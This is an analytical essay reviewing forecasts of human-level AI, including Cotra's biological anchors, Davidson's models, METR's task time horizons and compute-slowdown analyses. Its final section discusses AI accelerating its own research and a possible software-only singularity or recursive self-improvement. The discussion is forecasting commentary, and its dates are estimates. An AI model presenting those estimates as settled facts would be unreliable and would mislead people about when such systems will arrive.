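A target like this makes a trend more reliable as long as the next step is physically possible and customers will pay for it, because companies work harder when they fall behind and their suppliers already know what to prepare. But it makes the trend more fragile once those conditions fail. If a few large manufacturers doubt that the next generation will be profitable, they delay their orders, their suppliers delay too, and companies stop following the schedule. A long run of successes is little help in predicting this, because the same shared plan produced all of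 them.

Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, argues that AI is in a similar position. Lu separates the work a model requires, which he calls *logical compute*, from the energy needed to do it:

energy used = logical compute / efficiency

Efficiency here includes better chips, lower-precision arithmetic, designs that use only part of the network at a time, and software that reduces the time chips sit idle. Scaling laws give the loss for a given amount of logical compute, but not what that compute costs. Each further reduction in loss takes more compute than the last, so efficiency has to keep doubling or the cost becomes prohibitive.

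Lu's formula shows how much the doublings matter. Suppose a developer uses the same amount of energy every year, starts with one year's worth of compute and adds to the total as time passes. If efficiency doubles *d* times a year, then after *t* years

share of avoidable loss remaining = (1 + (2^(*dt*) − 1) / (*d* ln 2))^(−*κ*)

where *κ* is the exponent that relates avoidable loss to compute. Lu's example uses *κ* = 0.063. After ten years, 86% of the avoidable loss remains if efficiency never improves, and 75% if it doubles every two years as in Moore's Law. The corrected 2022 constants imply a larger exponent of 0.18, which lowers those figures to 65% and 44%. Efficiency matters a great deal in both cases, but some progress continues without it.

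"Requires" is therefore too strong for the next few years, because developers can also increase compute by spending more. Higher spending accounts for about three-quarters of the recent growth in training compute. Lu's argument becomes much stronger once budgets stop rising, because growth would then come mainly from efficiency. The weak form of the scaling hypothesis could still be true, but progress along the curve would depend on something like Moore's Law.

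AI developers also lack an agreed schedule like the one chip makers had. Lu cites one estimate that the compute needed for a fixed result in image recognition halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2019, and another that the cost of running a model at GPT-3.5's level fell more than 280-fold in two years. The first rate is 0.75 halvings a year, and the second is about 4. The two figures measure different things, so neither could serve as a common target.

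Belief in scaling can still help make part of the forecast come true, because investors who expect better models pay for more chips. But it can't change the loss that a given training run reaches, so it is a much stronger reason to expect compute to keep growing than to expect the scaling law to hold. Even that growth depends on the decisions of a handful of companies, since they hold most of the world's AI compute.

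### The dispute over the outside view

Some critics reject estimates like these because they think human-level AI has no useful precedents. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about this on a mailing list in October 2005. Yudkowsky said that an outside view needs past cases that are nearly interchangeable, and that there is no outside view of when AI will arrive. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Hanson (2005) proposed using past predictions of supposedly unprecedented events as the reference class. A forecaster could count how many came true and how long they took. Someone replied in the same thread that if a reference class isn't obvious, nobody can make one up and call the result an outside view.

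Yudkowsky (2010) developed the objection in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, but accepted that the outside view works for tasks such as homework. In one study, Japanese students expected to finish essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it, which is when they said they usually finished. The new essay was as similar to their past essays as those were to each other, so the students could have ignored their plans and predicted their usual finishing time.

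AI offers no such set of cases, and people can choose a class that gives the answer they want. Yudkowsky called this "reference class tennis". A commenter, taw, grouped the arrival of superhuman AI with prophecies of a new world, none of which had come true. Hanson grouped it with the rise of animal brains, humans, farming and industry, and inferred that the economy might next double every week or two. Yudkowsky said that if he had to choose a class, it would be the origin of life and the beginning of human design. These classes give very different forecasts, and the past cases don't show which to use.

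Hanson replied that he saw the inside and outside views as a continuum and had never meant to end the discussion with one projection. He thought people should compare how well each way of grouping cases had worked in the past. This test is sensible, but it works best where there are many past forecasts to check.

Daniel Kokotajlo (2021), who now leads the AI Futures Project, argues in *Taboo “Outside View”* that people use the term for almost anything, including extending a trend, deferring to experts and distrusting ideas that sound strange. He guesses that only about a fifth of uses involve a reference class. The other methods benefit from the reputation that reference classes earned in forecasting research. He does not object to reference classes, but wants people to name the method they are using. One reviewer thought permanently banning the term went too far and that asking people to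 be more specific would be enough.

Kokotajlo's advice is useful here. Extending the price-performance curve is trend extrapolation, and applying Laplace's rule to it adds an assumption about how trends end. Neither uses a reference class, which would give the frequency with which similar trends have ended.

The evidence that reference classes help comes mostly from forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) tested a training course of less than an hour that taught forecasters several skills, including starting from reference classes. Over four years, trained forecasters' error scores were 6 to 11% lower than untrained forecasters'. This result alone can't show which skills helped. But according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, trained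 forecasters also noted which parts of the course they had used for each prediction, and using reference classes was associated with greater accuracy.

Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, called the 2016 evidence "far from decisive" because it relied on what forecasters said they had done. They trained software to recognise comparison classes in forecasters' written explanations. For example, when asked whether North Korea would launch a medium-range missile that summer, one person speculated about Kim Jong Un's need for attention, while another noted that the last such launch had been in 2017. The best forecasters used comparison classes, as the second person did, more often. This correlation doesn't show that comparison classes made them more accurate, since skilled forecasters may also do other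 things better.

These findings contradict the claim that base rates are useless, but they don't settle the argument about AI. The tournament questions covered periods of several weeks to about a year, and in one 2019 tournament only 15 of 399 questions were about technology.

The two claims also differ in how many similar cases a forecaster can find. For computing costs, a reasonable reference class is Farmer and Lafond's original collection of 66 technologies, 53 of which (80%) fell significantly in cost. For the step from lower loss to useful abilities, the closest equivalent is the set of 46 tasks that Lourie and colleagues checked, of which only 39% followed a simple curve. These percentages are better starting points than a reference class chosen to support a conclusion, though neither is the chance of reaching human-level AI.

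## What earlier compute-based forecasts predicted and how they fared

Since the 1980s, forecasters have used computing trends to predict when human-level AI will arrive, and they have predicted the hardware much better than the AI. In 1988 Hans Moravec forecast the speed of future supercomputers well, but human-level AI did not arrive with them. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra's forecast of the price of computing was close, and her median date for human-level AI was near 2050. That date now looks too late, mainly because algorithms have improved much faster than she expected.

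### Moravec's and Kurzweil's dates

In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec estimated from the retina that the human brain performs about 10 trillion (10¹³) operations per second. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to reach it by 2030. Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, dates such supercomputers to 2008. Japan's Earth Simulator already exceeded 10¹³ operations per second in 2002, but it cost far more than $10 million.

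Yudkowsky and the AI Futures Project, in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), both read Moravec as predicting human-level AI itself for about 2010. The passage about prices gives dates only for the hardware, so Moravec may have meant a period from 2010 to 2030. In 1999 he moved his date to 2040. By then he had raised his estimate of the brain's computing power tenfold, but that adds only five years if computing power doubles every 18 months.

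Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, both used the same method around 2000 to predict human-level AI in the late 2020s. Those dates haven't passed yet, but Nordhaus's data contradict the smooth cost curve Kurzweil relied on.

A better estimate of the brain's speed would not have fixed the method. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Biological Anchors* (2022), cites a later study by the researcher Joe Carlsmith, who estimated that the brain performs between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ operations per second. A Japanese supercomputer had reached 10¹⁷ by the time Alexander wrote, so any figure in Carlsmith's range would have given a date no later than 2022.

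The method also ignored the computation needed to create a brain-sized program by training, which is far more than the computation needed to run one. Training GPT-3 took roughly 10²³ FLOP, which would have taken about 300 years at 10 trillion operations per second.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, instead estimated the compute needed for training. She asked when a developer could afford to train a "transformative model", a single model whose copies would amount to transformative AI. She warned in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) that her numbers were "very much in flux".

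In her 2020 biological anchors report, Ajeya Cotra started from a brain speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and assumed that an artificial network would need ten times as much to match it. At about ten operations per parameter per second, that implies a network with 10¹⁵ parameters. Scaling laws then gave a training requirement of roughly 10³⁰ FLOP multiplied by the *horizon length* in seconds, which is how much experience the model needs before anyone can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. The horizon might be a few seconds for writing a sentence and years for running a company.

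Cotra didn't know which horizon was right, so she used three. She added three estimates based on other biological quantities and gave each of the six a weight. Epoch AI summarises these "anchors" as follows:

| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median FLOP with 2020 algorithms | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in one brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
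| Genome | Network with one parameter per byte of the human genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | Computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

Cotra kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that every anchor was too low. Alexander gives the short horizon 20% and the long one 15%, but the three horizons add up to the same total.

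The second half of the model estimates when someone could afford this much compute. In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP. Cotra assumed the price of compute would halve every 2.5 years and level off after a millionfold fall. She expected spending on the largest training run to reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1% of the largest economy's GDP.

For algorithms, she relied mainly on the image-recognition study that Lu also cites, which found a halving time of 16 months. She lengthened this to two to three years because researchers can work directly towards a well-defined benchmark but not towards a transformative model that nobody has built.

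A requirement of 10³³ FLOP shows how the parts fit together. At 2020 prices, it would cost 10¹⁶ dollars, or ten quadrillion. If the price and the compute requirement each halve every 2.5 years, then *t* years after 2020

cost = 10¹⁶ × 2^(−*t*/2.5) × 2^(−*t*/2.5)

spending = 10⁹ × 2^((*t* − 5)/2)

The two are equal when *t* is 19.8, so a developer could afford the training run in about 2040, for roughly $170 billion. A requirement ten times higher would add only two and a half years, or about four years once spending reached its cap. This is why anchors that differ by many orders of magnitude can give dates within a few decades of each other.

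Cotra's full model gave an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050. This median is later than the one in the example because she put 70% of the weight on anchors above 10³³ or on the possibility that all the anchors are too low. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) recalled that these results were close to her overall view at the time, but she had since moved her own median to about 2040.

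### Davidson's feedback loop

Cotra's model left out how AI could help with AI research. Tom Davidson added this in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy. As AI does more of the work to improve chips and algorithms, effective compute grows faster, and the next AI system can do even more of that work.

*What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (Davidson, 2023) estimates how long it would take to go from AI that could readily do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them. The estimate divides the extra effective compute needed by the average rate at which effective compute grows. Davidson gave about a 50% chance that the transition would take less than three years and an 80% chance that it would take less than ten.

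According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026), adding the feedback from AI contributing to its own improvement moved the model's median from 2053 to 2043. Alexander thinks this feedback has barely begun to have an effect, so this part of the model is still largely untested.

### Forecast and measured growth

John Crox checked Davidson's assumptions in 2025 against data from Epoch AI, and Alexander applied the results to Cotra's model as well. They compare as follows, with expected growth in physical compute worked out from the other two figures:

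| Yearly growth | Expected | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Physical training compute | 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about three-quarters of the gap in effective compute. Alexander judged that both forecasters were close on spending and price-performance, though they had ignored the growing length of training runs. He attributed the error on algorithms to the choice of image-recognition task, an easy one where researchers had already found most of the large savings.

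More recent data support him on price-performance but less so on spending. Cotra's price trend has FLOP per dollar growing 1.32-fold a year, fairly close to the 1.49-fold that Epoch AI measured for chips. But she expected spending on the largest training run to grow only 1.41-fold a year after 2025, whereas Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that training costs were growing 3.5-fold a year.

Alexander describes the distance from GPT-3 to human-level AI as about twelve orders of magnitude, which would take

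ln 10¹² / ln 3.6 = 27.6 / 1.28 = 21.6 years

at the expected rate, and

ln 10¹² / ln 10.7 = 27.6 / 2.37 = 11.7 years

at the measured one. Counting from 2020, that gives about 2042 and 2032.

The full models give different dates because their growth rates change over time. Cotra's price, algorithm and spending trends after 2025 combine to give growth of only about 2.5-fold a year, and at that rate twelve orders of magnitude would take almost 31 years. She also used a very wide range for the requirement instead of fixing it at twelve orders of magnitude. Davidson's growth rate rises as AI takes over research, which brings his date forward.

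Alexander reports that Davidson's model gives 2030 with Epoch AI's numbers, but that date also depends on Crox's lower estimate of the compute required. Faster growth alone moved the date from about 2040, Crox's figure for the original model, to late 2034. Crox then cut the compute requirement from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP, measured with 2022 algorithms. He based this on an estimate that the AI of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, which implied that full automation was much nearer than Davidson had assumed.

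The two changes together gave a date of late 2028. Crox's average of about 2030 also includes slower and faster scenarios. In the fastest, AI could do every task by the end of 2026, which has not happened. Measured growth explains only part of the move to 2030, and the rest depends on a rough guess about how much research AI could already do.

### Yudkowsky's missing factors

Yudkowsky had argued that no forecast of this kind could work. In his account, the arrival date of AI depends on the computing power available, how much researchers know about building AI, and how much computing power AI requires at each level of knowledge. Moravec could extrapolate only the available computing power, so he could be exactly right about it and still have no idea when AI would arrive.

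This describes Moravec's failure well. Cotra did estimate the other two factors, but Yudkowsky didn't trust her anchors. He also expected new methods to change the compute requirement in ways that a steady rate of algorithmic progress could not represent. In 1900, for example, no amount of extra effort with existing methods would have produced a working aeroplane. He thought that if current methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones first.

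Alexander argues that no such break has occurred and that progress has remained measurable in effective compute. He credits Yudkowsky with expecting AI before 2050, but points out that existing methods improved quickly instead of giving way to new ones.

A forum commenter replied to Alexander in February 2026 that this was too generous to Cotra, because reasoning models were the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind. Each earlier GPT generation had used about a hundred times as much training compute as the one before. GPT-5 probably used less than ten times as much as GPT-4, yet ability kept rising. The gains of o1 and o3 over GPT-4o support this point. But reasoning models still use neural networks and improve with compute, so they are weaker evidence that forecasting from compute can't work at all.

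The reply's other objection is to the anchors. Multiplying five rough guesses usually gives a result within a factor of five if each guess is within a factor of two, but the result can be completely wrong if one guess has no connection to the answer. The evolution anchor treats the average animal as a nematode worm, and it is hard to see why computation in worms should determine what an AI developer needs. Alexander replies in effect that the extreme anchors cancel out, and that keeping only a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the date. That makes the result less sensitive to the evolution anchor, but it doesn't show that the remaining anchor is right.

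David Schneider-Joseph, in a comment Alexander highlighted in *Open Thread 422*, found a similar problem in Cotra's comparison of machine learning with the brain. Cotra estimated that machine learning was about 2.5 orders of magnitude behind, partly by comparing other inventions with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys. Most of those comparisons would have given much the same answer 20 years earlier or later, but even at the slow rate Cotra assumed, algorithms would improve by 2.4 orders of magnitude in 20 years, almost the whole gap.

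### Moore's Law and the suspicious 30 years

The blogger nostalgebraist had a different criticism, that Cotra's model did little more than assume Moore's Law would continue. If computing keeps getting cheaper for long enough, even an enormous computing requirement becomes affordable. Without further hardware improvement, the model's probability of transformative AI by 2100 fell from 78% to 34%.

The effect is large, as expected after removing about seven orders of magnitude of improvement from a model whose compute requirement spans more than 20. The remaining 34% does not depend on that improvement, so the model did not rely on cheaper hardware alone. nostalgebraist's criticism applies best to Cotra's long-run probabilities, because a date in the 2030s requires much less improvement in chips.

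Alexander thinks AI is on track to arrive before Moore's Law breaks down, in which case the objection hardly matters, though this can't be confirmed until AI arrives. He gives nostalgebraist more credit for remarking in passing that Cotra had based her algorithm forecast on one study and had spent less time on that forecast than on any other part of her report, as Cotra herself had said.

Other critics distrusted the date itself. "Platt's Law", a joke named after the writer Charles Platt, holds that forecasters always put human-level AI 30 years away, and Cotra's median was 32 years away. Some readers suspected that she would have adjusted another input if a faster rate for algorithms had produced a shocking date. Alexander came to doubt this because the image-recognition study was the only suitable one she had.

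In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, argued that comparing Cotra with earlier forecasters did little to undermine her work. He saw her method as a way to bound AI timelines, not pinpoint them. On that reading, the 2050s were closer to a latest plausible date than a best guess, so an earlier arrival would not refute the model. But Cotra also gave an 8% chance of arrival by 2030, and readers used her median as a forecast.

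### How one fixed number hid the uncertainty

Marius Hobbhahn, who later led the AI safety group Apollo Research, complained in 2022 that Cotra's model was overconfident. She had given the compute requirement a wide distribution but used single values for the rates at which prices fell and algorithms improved. The earlier example shows how much this mattered. Each row below changes one rate and leaves everything else as it was:

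| Assumption changed | When 10³³ FLOP becomes affordable |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Compute requirement halves every 3 years | 2041 |
| Compute requirement halves every 2 years | 2038 |
| Compute requirement halves every 16 months, as in image recognition | 2036 |
| Algorithms improve threefold a year, as measured | 2030 |
| FLOP per dollar grows 1.49-fold a year, as measured for chips | 2037 |

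Varying the rate of algorithmic progress within Cotra's own range moves the date by only three years, while using the measured rate moves it by ten. Alexander's experiments in 2022 also made the forecast look more robust than it was. He changed the anchor weights, the spending cap and several growth rates together, and the median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. Cotra had published tools that let people try other values, but they could find the problem only by entering a much faster rate of algorithmic progress.

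Hobbhahn correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra assumed, though he had two more years of data. If Cotra had used a distribution for that rate, her forecast might have given much more weight to the early 2030s. It would also have spread further toward later dates, because algorithms could have improved more slowly than she expected.

Some forecasters accepted parts of Cotra's model without accepting its conclusion. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* describes a tournament in which superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, gave a 3.8% chance of transformative AI by 2070. Cotra's model gave about 35% when it used their forecasts of its inputs. The superforecasters evidently either doubted that enough compute would lead to transformative AI or had not worked out what their other answers implied.

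### What an accurate hardware trend was worth

In the example, a perfect forecast of chip price-performance would have moved Cotra's date by less than three years. Moravec's accurate hardware forecast helped him even less, because he was wrong about how much computing power human-level AI would require. It did support his broader view that slow machines had been holding AI back. Epoch AI observes that many of the neural-network methods that succeeded in the 2010s were decades old and became competitive only when researchers had enough compute.

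The record since 2020 is a much better test of Cotra's growth rates than of her compute requirement. If algorithms have improved threefold a year for six years, the estimated 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP used to train GPT-6 Astra is equivalent to about 7 × 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, almost 70 times the median of the lifetime anchor. AI has not yet changed the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, so the anchor was probably too low, as Cotra suspected when she gave it only 5% of the weight.

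The other anchors start at 10³² FLOP, more than a hundred times what the largest models have used on this measure. Alexander argues that the short-horizon anchor is also too low, because AI can already do most tasks that take people seconds. But Cotra's horizon length describes the feedback a model needs during training, and a model trained with short horizons may be able to do much longer tasks afterwards. Success on short tasks therefore doesn't rule out the short-horizon anchor, and no model has yet used enough effective compute to test it directly.

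## What present evidence says about particular dates

Forecasts that use almost no information about AI give human-level AI a small chance of arriving in the next ten years. Forecasts that extrapolate from the abilities of current models give much earlier dates, some in 2027. The early dates depend on how high AI must score on existing scales to count as human-level and how much AI is already speeding up its own development, and nobody has established either.

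### Counting failed attempts

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, published two years before his compute-based model, Davidson (2021) imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began. Each year this person hears how much effort has gone into the field and that nobody has yet built programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

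Laplace's rule is a poor guide here, because its even odds on the first trial would have given AI researchers in 1956 a 91% chance of succeeding within ten years. Even after 64 years of failure, the rule gives a 20% chance of arrival by 2036. Davidson replaced it with a formula that lets the forecaster choose the starting point:

chance that the next trial succeeds = 1 / (*N* + *n*/*v*)

Here 1/*N* is the chance of success on the first trial, *n* is the number of failures so far, and *v* is how firmly the forecaster holds the initial estimate. If *N* is 100, 100 failures lower the chance to 1 in 200 when *v* is 1, but only to 1 in 110 when *v* is 10.

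Davidson used reference classes to choose *N*. One was ambitious goals that a serious scientific field had set out to reach, and his 11 examples took a median of 75 years. He settled on a first-year chance of 1 in 300, with a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, but called all the arguments behind these numbers fairly weak.

With *N* = 300, *v* = 1 and 64 failures by the end of 2020, the chance for 2021 was 1 in 364. The chance of failing in all 16 years to 2036 is

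363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379

because every number in between cancels. The chance of arrival by 2036 is therefore 16/379, or 4.2%. If 2026 also ends without human-level AI, only ten trials remain and the figure falls to 10/379, or 2.6%.

Davidson's central estimate for 2036 rises to 15% if a trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount of training compute rather than a year. This is partly because he expected compute to grow quickly, which would fit many trials into a short time. He also gave half the weight to starting the count only when developers could afford to run a brain-sized program for two weeks, which discards most of the past failures. When the count started in 1956, his central inputs gave 7% if the largest training run cost $100 million by 2036 and 13% if it cost $100 billion.

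Training compute has since grown much faster than in the cheaper scenario, which had it rising by 3.3 orders of magnitude between 2020 and 2036. GPT-6 Astra's estimated training compute is already 3.5 orders of magnitude above GPT-3's. By this count, 16 years' worth of trials have taken place in six years, and all of them failed.

Davidson averaged the methods, including one that counts researchers' working years, and got about an 8% chance of human-level AI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. He deliberately left out any evidence of how close AI had come. In 2021 he thought this made his near-term figures too high, since the best systems were far from human level, but it now probably makes them too low. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) advises against this approach when a forecaster knows what fraction of the progress is complete, which capability measurements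 are meant to estimate.

### How long a task AI can complete

The best-known measurements are the time horizons published by METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a set of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Software can score each one automatically. METR pays skilled people to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task. An AI agent then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve of the form

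chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*H*)^*s*)

where *t* is the time a person needs, *s* sets how steeply success falls on longer tasks, and *H* is the 50% time horizon. A task of length *H* gives the agent an even chance.

The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the AI works on it. It also doesn't mean that the AI has a 50% chance of solving every task of that length. GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solves about a third, never solves another third, and sometimes solves the rest.

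From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months, and more recently it has doubled about every four. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by spring 2026 METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at "at least" 16 hours. METR considers measurements beyond that length unreliable. The enlarged task set that METR (2026) released in January already contained relatively few tasks that the newest models failed.

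Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues responded in November with an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), that added much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities kept improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that need judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

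Other checks suggest that the growth rate is more trustworthy than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human times, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47%. A 2.3-fold error equals only 1.2 doublings, or about five months at the recent rate.

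Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested whether each doubling of the time horizon is equally hard. Using 228 tasks and 26 AIs, he found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, then climbs steadily. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. Some of the past growth was easy for this reason, but the best models are now far past the 30-minute mark.

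A more serious objection is that benchmark tasks are tidier than real work. The people METR pays to do each task know little about its background, so a task it rates at two hours is closer to two hours of work for a new contractor than for an experienced employee. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared METR-style estimates with figures that OpenAI and Google released on their internal use of AI. At 80% reliability, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's horizon for real tasks and 41 times as long as Google's.

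If that gap stayed constant, it would delay any milestone by about five doublings, or 20 months at the four-month rate. Naam finds it is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. Four months of data from one company can't establish a trend. But if performance on real work improves more slowly than performance on the benchmark, each later milestone will be delayed by more.

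### The missing threshold

To turn a time horizon into a date for human-level AI, a forecaster has to decide how long a horizon is long enough. Nobody has measured this. The next table starts from 16 hours in April 2026 and extends the trend to three possible thresholds, counting 167 working hours in a month and 2,000 in a year:

| Horizon taken as human-level | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
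|---|---|---|
| One working month | 2027 | 2028 |
| One working year | 2028 | 2030 |
| Ten working years | 2029 | 2032 |

The dates are close together because each doubling takes only months. But every row assumes that the horizon for software applies to other work, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. The date of human-level AI depends on the slowest important kinds of work. A kind that lagged software by three orders of magnitude would be ten doublings behind, which would add more than three years at the faster rate and almost six at the slower one.

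It's also unclear whether any horizon, however long, would be sufficient. Someone who runs a department for a year deals with changing goals and colleagues who disagree, and no automatic test can score the result. METR denies, for similar reasons, that an eight-hour horizon would let AI take over every job.

The Epoch Capabilities Index covers more benchmarks but has the same problem. Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason at length. GPT-4 scored about 7 points above GPT-3.5, so the best score now rises by about twice that gap each year. No published result establishes how many points away human-level AI is. If it were 50 points, a number chosen only for illustration, reaching it would take 3.6 years at the faster rate and 8.3 at the slower one.

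Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no scale of AI capability has units of equal size. A one-point gain on a benchmark may be a small improvement at one level and a large one at another, whereas a rise of one degree Celsius is the same amount of warming at any temperature. A straight line on the index could therefore hide either a slowdown or an acceleration in the capabilities that matter for doing people's work.

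The evidence also covers some abilities better than others. When Epoch AI checked whether progress had accelerated, the three measures that showed acceleration most clearly were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can check answers and reinforcement learning works best. These trends are strong evidence that AI will soon do much longer programming tasks, but weaker evidence about when it will do all cognitive work.

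### From compute growth to time horizons

The horizon trend has run alongside rapid growth in compute, so it may not survive a slowdown. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out how much it would suffer. They assumed that effective compute, *AC*, determines the time horizon *H*, where *C* is training compute and *A* is algorithmic efficiency. Both compute and the horizon grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, which in their model implies a power law:

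*H* ∝ (*AC*)^*γ*

If growth means the yearly change in a quantity's logarithm, then

growth of *H* = *γ* × (growth of *C* + growth of *A*)

The next step explains where better algorithms come from. Researchers find them by running experiments, which use an amount of compute *E*:

growth of *A* ∝ *E*^*λ* / *A*^*β*

More experiments speed up progress, but improvements get harder to find as algorithms get better. Algorithms can improve at a steady rate only if the top and bottom of this fraction grow equally fast. That requires *λ* × growth rate of *E* = *β* × growth rate of *A*, so algorithms improve at *λ*/*β* times the growth rate of experimental compute.

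If a developer also divides its compute between training and experiments in fixed proportions, both kinds grow at the same rate, and

growth of *H* = *γ* × (1 + *λ*/*β*) × growth of compute

Everything before the last term is constant. Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of the horizon, because it slows both the training runs and the search for better algorithms.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate *γ* at about 0.45 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for *λ*/*β* at OpenAI. With these values, ten times the compute would lengthen the horizon about 7.7-fold once algorithms had caught up. If compute grew fivefold a year, the horizon would double roughly every six months, close to what METR has measured. If compute grew only through better chips, at 1.49-fold a year, the horizon would double about every two years.

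Testing the power law required models that used the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. The test used two families with downloadable weights, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, and most of the horizons were estimated from other benchmarks. Across about four orders of magnitude of compute, a single slope explained 91% of the variation within each model family and benchmark. The largest models fell a little below the line, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, which is an inefficient way to use more compute. Correcting for this with the Chinchilla formula raised the share explained to 95%.

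The test supports the model but can't confirm it, because the test covered only two families of fairly weak models and some of the bend remained after the correction. The same data imply that algorithms improved about 3.5-fold a year, but the 95% interval runs from about 2-fold to 37-fold.

The forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections from September 2025, in which compute grows at close to its past rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. AI with a one-month horizon at 50% reliability would then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them would have to happen during the slowdown. If the bend among the largest models is real, even a one-week horizon would be delayed by seven years instead of two.

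Those dates are based on a doubling time of seven months. If the horizon keeps doubling every four months, AI reaches a one-month horizon in 2027, before OpenAI's projected slowdown begins, and most of the four-year delay disappears. A slowdown would then matter mainly for horizons of a year or more, and for the kinds of work in which AI lags.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Whitfill and colleagues assume that only experimental compute limits algorithmic progress, so extra researchers, human or artificial, would not speed it up. They acknowledge that the assumption is contestable and that it rules out a *software-only singularity*, in which AI improves its own algorithms faster and faster without needing more chips.

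They also tried a version in which the number of human researchers matters. Halving compute growth then cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small because the staff is growing only 1.6-fold a year, and AI labour could grow much faster. If AI labour made OpenAI's research workforce effectively ten times larger every year while compute stayed fixed, the horizon would still double about once a year, given the same constants. The tenfold figure is illustrative, and the formula assumes that labour can keep substituting for experiments, which is the point in dispute.

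The most direct evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Anthropic gave METR access to internal training figures, benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviews with staff. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the findings. METR found that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration, and it saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further.

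Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz adds that the released models alone fit a simpler pattern, with a single jump at Mythos Preview and otherwise no change of pace. The acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are included.

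A smaller METR experiment is easier to interpret. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a program for training models run faster, with help from either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People using Fable 5 matched in about 4.4 hours what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The experiment compared two AI models on one task that suits them. It shows that newer models save researchers more time, but not how much faster a whole company improves its AI, since experiments still have to wait for chips.

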